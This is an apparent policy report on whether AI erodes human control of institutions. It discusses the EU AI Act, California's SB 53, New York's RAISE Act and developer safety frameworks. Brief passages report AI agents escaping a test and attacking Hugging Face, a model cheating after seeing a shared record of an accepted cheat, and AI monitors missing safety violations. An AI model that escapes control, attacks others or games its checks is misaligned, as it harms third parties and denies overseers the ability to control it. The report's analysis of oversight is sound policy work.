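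Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, adds that trust in institutions and respect for their rules were declining long before generative AI. He compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house that is already burning. He also reads the dispute as one about caution, in which Perlman weighs harms against benefits in the ordinary way, while Hartzog and Silbey treat the possible loss as too great and too permanent to risk.

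The remedies in *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026) are milder than that. The paper discusses this mismatch and the case for tools designed for a particular institution. For instance, a court could use a system that finds relevant precedents but leaves the judge to write the reasons. That would preserve more of the judge's skill than a general chatbot that drafts the whole opinion.

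### Change at the speed of organisations

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's growing abilities will not by themselves determine what happens to institutions. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than to a separate species with its own plans. A new technology matters only once people have built useful products and reorganised their work around them. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking AI, which would mean that institutions still needed people.

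Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply this view to much more capable systems. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up the search for new drugs while clinical trials still take years. They want institutions to change rather than simply resist, so they also ask which parts of a trial could safely be faster.

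Their view is a serious challenge to the gradual disempowerment argument, because if replacing people takes years of reorganisation, voters, unions and courts will have time to respond while institutions still need them. Kapoor and colleagues also call resilience, society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital whose doctors regularly practise without AI is more resilient and keeps the human skill and bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose. A government can support such practice without first deciding whose forecast is right.

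Legal practice fits this account so far. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that grew out of the essay, predicts that AI will spread slowly through the profession and reports that better models have not yet led to more reliable legal products. Adoption looks faster in some fields where mistakes are dangerous. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure, and that it is being adopted faster than its risks can be managed.

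Individuals also adopt AI faster than institutions do. Anyone can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while a court needs years to change its procedures, which is partly why claimants have been able to overwhelm public offices. Slow institutional change protects people from hasty replacement, but it also delays the reforms that Kapoor and colleagues want. A slow process can still go in the wrong direction. The firms in the example above took over half the market with only a small advantage, though everyone else would have a good chance to stop them over 46 years.

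### Whether honest AI advisers would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised another objection when the paper appeared. If developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its user wants, he argued, people could ask their systems where events are heading and have the systems represent them. They would then surely notice that they were losing influence and do something about it.

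Good advisers would help people notice the problem, but acting on the warning is harder when each person gains from the change that harms everyone. Suppose a region has 1,000 firms, and each can save $100,000 a year by replacing its staff. Each firm that does so reduces local spending, which costs every one of the 1,000 firms $200 a year. A firm that acts alone gains $99,800, but if all of them do it, each loses $100,000. An honest adviser would explain this and still tell each owner that replacing staff is more profitable, whatever the other firms do.

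Advisers could also help the firms negotiate an agreement to keep their staff, at far lower cost than a thousand lawyers. That would be a gain, and Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among their possible remedies. But somebody would have to enforce the agreement, so the plan depends on courts and governments that still answer to people. In a follow-up essay, Kulveit (2025) complains that critics often shift the problem from one institution to another in this way, expecting the state to fix the economy and then culture or the economy to keep the state accountable.

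For example, a government could redistribute AI profits by taxing them and paying everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for their living, and it would no longer need them for revenue. People might still control the government through elections, but they would have more to lose by opposing it.

People could instead own shares in AI companies, but Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's (2025) argument that property does not protect influence for long when an economy changes quickly. English landowners held most of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began, but lost power to manufacturers. Many of them stayed rich for generations, however, so the example is better evidence that people would lose control than that they would become poor.

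Today's AI systems are not yet the advisers Greenblatt has in mind. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as a reviewer of other AI activity. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it was also shown the model's written-out reasoning. People may also get advisers of unequal quality without realising it, as Anthropic's employees did in the trading experiment described earlier.

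### What the evidence supports by December 2026

Employment data show some replacement but no general loss of workers' bargaining power. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, and their later updates showed a wider gap. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations and found no measurable effect on pay or hours. Young people may therefore be finding it harder to enter some professions while established workers see little change. This is consistent with firms investing less in skills they expect AI to replace, but employers also cut junior hiring in ordinary downturns.

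Workers' share of income would be a more direct measure of how much the economy needs them. Kulveit and colleagues say the US share has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, but Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) estimated that workers' share of corporate income worldwide fell by about five percentage points between 1975 and 2012. That fall came before modern AI, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

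In public administration, AI has mostly taken over individual tasks rather than decisions. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that a bureaucracy would still need people even with human-level AI. If they are right, governments will continue to depend somewhat on officials.

Hartzog and Silbey point to an older case in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of benefit fraud. An algorithm helped select whom to investigate, but officials stopped the payments, and harsh rules let them reclaim the full amount for small errors. People, too, can apply a bad rule without mercy. Public accountability still worked, though far too late for many families, because journalists, lawyers and members of parliament eventually exposed the scandal and the government resigned in January 2021.

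AI companies provide the best evidence that an organisation can quickly shift skilled work to machines. Faisal, citing figures collected by the AI Security Institute, reports that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In September, OpenAI valued the use of its research agents at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. People still have an important role at these companies. When Kapoor and colleagues tested whether leading agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

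Researchers have sometimes used their employers' need for them to influence company decisions. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military after thousands of employees protested and some resigned. Such a protest would probably have less influence at a company whose AI can do more of the research. Nobody has yet shown that AI has changed a company's decision in this way, and the staff who direct AI agents may have become harder to replace.

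The claim that losses in one area feed losses in others remains the most conjectural, and the prediction of a permanent collapse depends on it. In a simple model, an initial loss *a* of economic influence costs people *j* points of political influence for each point lost, and each point of lost political influence costs them *k* more points of economic influence. If *jk* is between −1 and 1, the total economic loss settles at

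*a*/(1 − *jk*).

Suppose *a* is 10 points. If *j* and *k* are both 0.5, the total loss is about 13 points. If both are 0.9, it is about 53 points, and if both reach 1, the losses grow without limit. But people who lose their jobs may also vote for stricter rules on AI. If this backlash makes *j* −0.5 while *k* stays at 0.5, the total loss is only 8 points.

Companies have used their wealth to weaken regulation, as the tobacco industry did for decades, which shows that *j* can be positive. Such campaigns have also met eventual backlashes, as when governments restricted smoking. Nobody has measured these effects for AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws, but they don't say at what point a loss becomes irreversible or give a date or probability for it.

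### The Manchester Compact and the limits of oversight

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on 30 November 2026 for an international agreement that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain hopes to conclude it as the Manchester Compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four proposed guardrails:

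- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The proposal followed a warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham* by de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), the directors of the AI Security Institute. Faisal quotes their view, held with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026) adds that the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods. It plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami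 in mid-December.

Independent checkers would need stronger powers than Britain gives them now. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. A company that found the checks inconvenient could withdraw. Only Parliament can give the institute the power to compel companies, and a G20 agreement would probably not be binding unless its members passed their own laws.

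Even a compact that worked perfectly would mainly address the control of AI systems, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about people's control of institutions. Imagine a benefits ministry that runs on AI. The system follows the minister's instructions exactly, inspectors can examine it, and an official can switch it off at any time. If the minister decides to cut payments unfairly, these safeguards will help carry out the cut correctly. Such a cut used to be harder because thousands of clerks had to cooperate and the government needed the claimants' future work and taxes.

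Requiring a person to approve each decision would restore some of that friction, and EU law already requires human oversight of certain AI systems. But an official who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and a ministry could easily replace one who refused too often. Kulveit and colleagues regard mandatory oversight mostly as a stopgap. The more money such a rule costs, the more reason companies and countries have to get round it, and those that do may become the most powerful. An agreement among the G20, whose members produce about 85% of the world's output, would reduce that incentive if the members kept to it.

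Governments can also make themselves depend on people by law. An English court that tries a serious crime normally needs a jury of ordinary citizens to convict, although a judge alone would be quicker. Parliament must regularly renew the legislation that keeps the British armed forces in existence. These rules give people a veto that does not depend on the value of their labour, so the rules could survive a large fall in the economic need for workers. A similar rule could require the police to have a minimum number of human officers, each free to refuse, before using force against a crowd. Another could require a citizens' panel to vote before a ministry automated a whole class of decisions.

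Such rules would transfer well to more autonomous AI as long as a government could not ignore them. That is easier to ensure while a government would still need many soldiers, officials and judges to help it break them. Legislatures that want legal vetoes to last therefore have good reason to adopt them before automating those jobs.

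## The EU AI Act and autonomous agents

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires human oversight of certain AI systems, although this requirement will not apply until December 2027. Lawmakers adopted the Act in June 2024, before agents that carry out long tasks came into wide use. The European Commission maintains that the Act covers these agents anyway.

### Duties by use and duties by capability

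Most of the Act treats AI systems as products. A company that puts a system on the market is its provider, and an organisation that uses it is a deployer. Their duties depend mainly on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, and classes some other uses as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. For most other systems, the Act requires at most transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

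| AI system | Main treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| An assistant that helps people write letters and claims | Transparency duties |
| An agent that ranks job applicants | High-risk |
| An agent that decides who is entitled to a public benefit | High-risk |
| A chatbot made to influence how people vote | High-risk |

The Act regulates the AI that a benefits office uses to decide claims much more closely than the AI that people use to write them. Claimants have no duties under the Act, because the definition of a deployer on the European Commission's *Article 3* page excludes personal, non-professional use.

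Providers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties, whatever people use the models for. They must document their models, and if a model carries "systemic risk", they must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

An agent can fall under both sets of duties. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, explain that the law treats a model and an agent built on it as separate things. If a software firm builds a recruitment agent on OpenAI's model, OpenAI has the duties for the model and the firm has those for high-risk systems. An employer that uses the agent also has its own duties.

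### What counts as systemic risk

Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk meets three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
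- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", from a model into the many products that companies build on it.

AI-written requests that overwhelm a benefits office could meet the second and third conditions. Long delays harm people's right to a decision, and dozens of writing tools may use the same model. The requests would probably fail the first condition, because a cheap model well behind the frontier can write a good appeal.

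Risks from more autonomous agents might meet the first condition for a while, because an agent that finds claims and pursues them for weeks may at first need one of the most advanced models. Once cheap models can do the same, many more people will use such agents, but the risk will no longer be specific to the most advanced models. A literal reading of the definition would then exclude the risk just as it became widespread. The Commission could read "specific to" more loosely, but a company could challenge that reading in court.

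### The computing threshold

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate for language models is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and *D* is the number of word pieces it learns from (its tokens). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Another two trillion tokens would put it over.

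Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the Act's explanation of what counts towards the total. The total includes all computing meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. It does not include the computing people use to run the model after release, or the tools they connect to it.

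Both can make a model much more capable. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family that performed about as well as a larger OpenAI reasoning model by generating many answers and repeatedly combining them. Alibaba reported training the family on about 36 trillion tokens, so the formula puts the model's training compute at less than a tenth of the threshold. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown security flaw. Others can copy such methods cheaply once they are published.

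If tools and extra computing make a model perform like one trained with *k* times as many operations, a model trained with 10²⁵/*k* operations can match one at the 10²⁵-operation threshold. With *k* = 5, that is 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want governments to keep rules for models and add rules for agents, companies and cloud services.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust the threshold when technological developments require it. It can also designate a smaller model as carrying systemic risk. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's autonomy, its scalability, the tools it can use and its reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A small model behind many of Europe's filing agents could therefore qualify.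 But the Commission would first have to identify it, and a model's autonomy depends partly on who builds and uses the agent.

### What the Code of Practice makes companies assess

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, sets out in detail how a provider can assess systemic risk. Signing it is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. They must always assess four risks:

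- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

Harm to democratic or social institutions is not one of the four specified risks. The Code mentions democratic processes as something that manipulation could undermine, and again in a longer list of examples that signatories use to identify further risks. That list includes concentration of power and non-human welfare, but not courts or public administration. Early drafts specified more risks, including infringements of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

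If one operator used a swarm of fake residents to support a new bridge, this could count as harmful manipulation because the operator would be deceiving many people. Thousands of sincere letters would not count as manipulation, even if they badly delayed the planning office. A signatory would have to identify the risk of such delays itself, and would then have good reason, under the legal definition, to take it no further.

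Assessing models one at a time also makes their combined effect easy to miss. Suppose the office in the earlier example, which can handle 1,000 requests a week and receives 950, gets 20 more from each of four companies' assistants. The total rises to 1,030, and a backlog grows. One assistant alone would have raised the total to only 970, and if one of the four were withdrawn, the office would still receive 1,010. Each company could truthfully report that its own model would not overload the office alone and that withdrawing it would not end the overload. The Code does instruct signatories to gather information about similar models and market trends, so a careful company could still notice the problem.

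Incident reports would probably not reveal a backlog caused by AI-written appeals. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A chatbot that writes a good appeal has not malfunctioned, even if 10,000 other appeals are already waiting.

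The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms to assess their effects on elections and public debate, whether or not anyone is manipulating voters. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July, that assessment is also the starting point for supervising any AI system the platform contains. A company that offers the same system outside a large platform has no equivalent duty.

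### The case that the Act already covers agents

The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy, works out from its input how to produce outputs, and can thereby influence physical or virtual surroundings. Nannini and colleagues find that an agent meets every part of this definition. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* reaches the same conclusion and adds that the rules for general-purpose models also apply. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, took a similar view in April.

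Such a broad definition is harder to evade than a specific one. If the law defined an agent as software that takes ten steps without approval, a company could program its product to request approval after the ninth. Parts of the Act also address autonomy directly. Providers of high-risk systems must consider misuse that may result from interaction with other AI systems. The Code lists long-term planning, tool use and collusion between models among the possible sources of systemic risk, and requires signatories to test a model with the kinds of tools customers are likely to give it.

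The Act therefore applies to agents, but several of its duties fit them poorly, so it may not protect people from agents' failures.

### An agent with no fixed purpose

Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, argues that the high-risk rules only work if a provider can state what a system is for, foresee how people might misuse it and estimate the likely harm. A general agent does whatever its user needs, and a stated purpose of "helping users" is too broad to produce a useful list of risks. A narrower description would be easier to assess but would not match how people use the agent.

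Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that sets up a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants would take on those duties. It is less clear how this rule applies when a manager tells an agent to "sort out the vacancy" and the agent ranks the applicants without being told to. The manager may not know that a high-risk use has taken place.

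Agents can also change after the provider has assessed them, for example by storing memories and adjusting their plans. A provider must reassess a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", which includes an unplanned change that affects whether the system complies. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. That could be a strength of the Act, since authorities who enforced this reading would keep such agents away from benefit claims and court files, but they would first need to detect the drift.

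For agents confined to a particular task, Faroldi proposes measuring risk as the expected number of rule violations. In its simplest form, this adds up the chance of breaking each rule:

*R* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*.

If a recruitment agent has a 2% chance per vacancy of contacting someone who has withdrawn, and a 1% chance of revealing personal data, *R* is 0.03, or an average of three violations per 100 vacancies. A regulator could give data leaks more weight. The measure works only if a tester can reproduce the agent's surroundings well enough to estimate these chances. For general agents, Faroldi suggests building systems that treat legal rules as reasons for action, but acknowledges this is technically demanding.

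### Oversight and the stop button

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) objects that an agent may act too fast for anyone to follow and may do things that nobody can undo. It may also have no safe state to stop in. An agent halted while moving a thousand claims between two databases could leave some missing from both.

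Suppose an agent at a benefits office decides a claim every ten seconds, and an official checks a sample of its decisions once an hour. If a fault makes the agent refuse everyone, it runs for half an hour on average before the next check and refuses 180 people. Pressing the stop button then prevents further refusals but doesn't reverse the ones already made.

An automatic limit would react faster. If the agent normally refuses one claim in five, a rule that paused it after ten refusals in a row would stop this fault in under two minutes. Chance alone would trigger the rule only about once in 12 million claims. Like the controls on stock orders, the rule would work without anyone watching. It would still miss a subtler fault, such as one that affected only people with two part-time jobs.

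Article 14 allows such limits because it requires oversight that suits a system's autonomy and lets providers build the measures into the system itself. A technical standard could therefore require automatic limits without changing the Act. The accuracy requirement would be harder to fix because it depends on having a correct answer to compare with. Gardhouse and Oueslati give the example of an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. Reasonable officials might disagree about who should come first, so a test would need some other measure, such as whether the agent treats similar families alike.

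### Duties spread along the supply chain

An agent may combine one company's model with a second company's software and a third company's tools. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that only the model's provider has to address the risk of deliberate misuse, while the agent's provider has general cybersecurity duties. Yet the agent's provider often decides which accounts and tools the agent can access, and therefore how much damage someone misusing it could do. Liability law, including the EU's Product Liability Directive, determines who pays for that damage.

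Responsibility becomes even less clear when agents affect one another. In Vaid's experiments, a model that rarely cheated alone nearly always cheated when given a shared record showing that a cheat had been accepted. Different parties had trained the model and built the record. The Code recognises collusion and poor coordination between AI systems as sources of risk. According to Gardhouse and Oueslati, however, it gives no guidance on reducing risks that arise only between agents, or on whether model providers are responsible for them.

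### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first bans on particular AI practices |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, and most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
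| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment, public benefits and the courts |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The duties for listed uses were originally due to apply in August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them by 16 months because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. If the length of tasks that agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 to 5 months, it will grow by a factor of 9 to 22 during the delay.

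The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. This exemption will probably matter less for agents if their providers often replace the underlying model.

Providers also lack instructions on applying the Act to agents. In its answer on the subject, the European Commission calls its thinking "only preliminary" and mentions a call for tenders on testing agents' safety and security. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists five sets of Commission guidelines published between February 2025 and July 2026, including one on prohibited practices and one on the definition of an AI system, but none is specifically about agents.

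European standards bodies aim to finish the main technical standards by the end of 2026. In early 2026, most were still confidential working drafts. Nannini and colleagues expect the standards to address some, but not all, of the difficulties of overseeing agents and limiting their access to other systems. Providers that follow an approved standard are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, so a vague standard on oversight would weaken Article 14 in practice.

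### What the AI Office can do now

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its formal powers on 2 August. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Office can demand documents, get access to models to test them and require corrective measures. The Commission can fine a model's provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

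The Commission has presented these powers as a fallback. In its enforcement FAQ, it calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first choice. Since 2025, it has used these talks to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* quotes an association of small technology companies that criticised Europe's "silence" after an autonomous AI intrusion in July. Talks can solve a problem faster than a formal case, but the public cannot see what a company has promised.

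The Commission has been more forceful under the Digital Services Act than under the AI Act. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act after sexualised images made with the AI tool Grok appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

Who supervises an agent depends on who built it. If the same company makes the agent and its model, the AI Office is generally responsible. If a start-up builds an agent on another company's model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. National authorities also supervise AI made for courts, even if one company built the whole system. Two regulators may therefore need to share what they know about a fault that comes from the combination of model and agent.

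### What European specialists expect

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 study of 29 European experts' views on the Act. It used a Policy Delphi, a series of anonymous questionnaires that brings out disagreements as well as consensus. In the first round, 81% thought AI was likely to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Only 34% expected the Act's risk-based approach to remain suitable as general-purpose AI became more capable, while 24% did not and the rest were neutral.

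In the second round, 84% of the experts considered enforcement resources important for keeping the Act effective. 61% said the same of a technology-neutral definition, and 61% of the risk-based approach itself. 80% also opposed continued reliance on self-regulation through industry standards, companies' own conformity checks and codes of practice.

The panel was so small that one person's answer could move a result by about five percentage points. Of the 203 people invited, 14% took part, including only two from industry in the first round and one in the second. The survey also predates the Code, the Omnibus and the wide use of agents. Its emphasis on resources still seems right for oversight and testing, which depend heavily on how well the authorities do their work. The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but more staff would not change the definition,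 which excludes lawful letters.

### Which parts could change in time

The AI Office could publish guidance on agents within months, because guidance needs no new legislation. The Commission can change the computing threshold through a delegated act, which Parliament or the member states can block. Changing the definition of systemic risk would take a new law, but that need not take years. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and lawmakers adopted it less than eight months later. They also added the ban on sexual images to it, so the EU can create new duties at that speed as well as postpone old ones.

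A revised Code could make harm to courts and public agencies a fifth risk that every signatory must assess. If the legal definition proved too narrow for that, companies could still volunteer to assess it. They could start by supplying figures that the institutions lack. German social courts cannot tell how many filings involve AI, but a company that runs a popular assistant could estimate how many appeals it drafts each week without revealing who asked for them. A sudden rise would give a court some warning before the appeals arrived. The figures would not cover people who run downloaded models on their own computers, because developers cannot see that use.

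## US law and company safety plans for frontier AI

The United States has no federal statute comparable to the EU AI Act. The most important American law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) comes from California, where several leading developers are based. The law lets each company write its own safety rules and then requires the company to follow them.

### How California's SB 53 works

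California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute specifically about frontier AI safety. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

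Each of these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover internal governance, security for unreleased models and responses to incidents, among other things (Brookings, *What is California’s AI safety law*). The company must update the plan every year (ZwillGen, 2025) and publish a report on each new frontier model it releases.

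Developers report some information only to the state. They must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. About every three months, large developers also send the office a summary of catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model evades the company's controls before anyone outside the company has used it.

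The law lists the topics a company's safety plan must cover but lets the company set the standards. For example, a company must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, but it chooses the threshold. Once a company publishes its plan, it must follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Even the smallest developer that the law counts as large earns that much in under 18 hours. Having to follow the plan also gives companies a reason to keep it vague, because a court can more easily find that a company broke a precise promise.

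### Fifty people, a billion dollars and one incident

The statute's text, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by the scale of the harm that a frontier model could help to cause. The threshold is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or, for property, damage or loss above $1 billion. The harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which a model does one of the following:

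- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists some exclusions, such as risks from publicly accessible information and from lawful activity by the federal government.

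Suppose AI-written appeals slow down a state's benefits offices, and a million claimants each lose $1,200 in interest and late rent while they wait. Their losses total $1.2 billion, which is above the threshold if they count as property losses. But the losses come from millions of separate letters sent over many months. Writing a lawful appeal is also not on the list, so the law would not cover this case even without the words "single incident".

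SB 53 covers harm to other institutions no better. A manipulated election may injure nobody and destroy no property. A crash caused by similar trading agents could reduce share values by far more than $1 billion, but the law does not count that loss as property damage.

These limits have advantages. A developer can test whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent, but would struggle to test for "harm to democracy", and a vague duty could discourage useful products. However, the narrow definition applies throughout the law. It determines what companies' plans must address, which risks from internal use they report, and which dangers employees can disclose under the law's whistleblower protections. From 2027, a state department must advise every year on whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but this review does not cover the definition of catastrophic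 risk, which only the legislature can change.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

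Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's final law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same company frameworks. The law therefore also excludes slow damage to a court or an agency. The two laws differ mainly in enforcement. Under New York's law, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of identifying it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

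New York is also giving a new office in its financial regulator the power to write rules. The office could adapt reporting requirements to more autonomous systems without waiting for the legislature, but it could not change the statute's definition of catastrophic risk.

An AI agent can do a lot before a 72-hour reporting deadline passes. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit over the attack, alleges that it lasted roughly two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Under either state's deadline, the report could arrive after such an attack had ended, when it would help officials investigate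 and warn others but not intervene.

### What the companies' plans cover

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging on regulating frontier AI through published company frameworks. These frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. The company tests whether a model could help someone cause serious harm and, if so, adds safeguards before using or releasing it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds. The company does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risk. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, explains how the company meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice.

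Anthropic calls its plan the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework.

| Plan | Dangers it singles out | Closest to institutional harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
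| Anthropic's policy, version 3, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI with wide access, automated research | Sabotage of organisations that rely on AI |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, AI that undermines human control | Harmful manipulation |

None of these plans sets a threshold for overloading courts or public offices. The closest category is manipulation, which would matter for elections. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a separate risk, but the 2025 version dropped it and left political uses to the company's other policies. The Governance Framework brought the category back, probably largely because of the EU Code.

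Capability thresholds also suit this kind of harm badly. The weekly work that an assistant creates for public offices is

*W* = *u* × *q* × *h*,

where *u* is the number of users, *q* is the number of official requests each user makes per week and *h* is the staff time each request takes. With two million users, one request per thousand users each week and three hours of work per request, *W* is 6,000 hours, or the full working week of 150 officials. If the number of users doubles, so does the work, even though the model has not become any more capable. A safety team that tested only the model would find no change.

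A plan that listed institutional harm as a risk would therefore need a trigger based on use, such as a sharp rise in the number of legal claims an assistant drafts.

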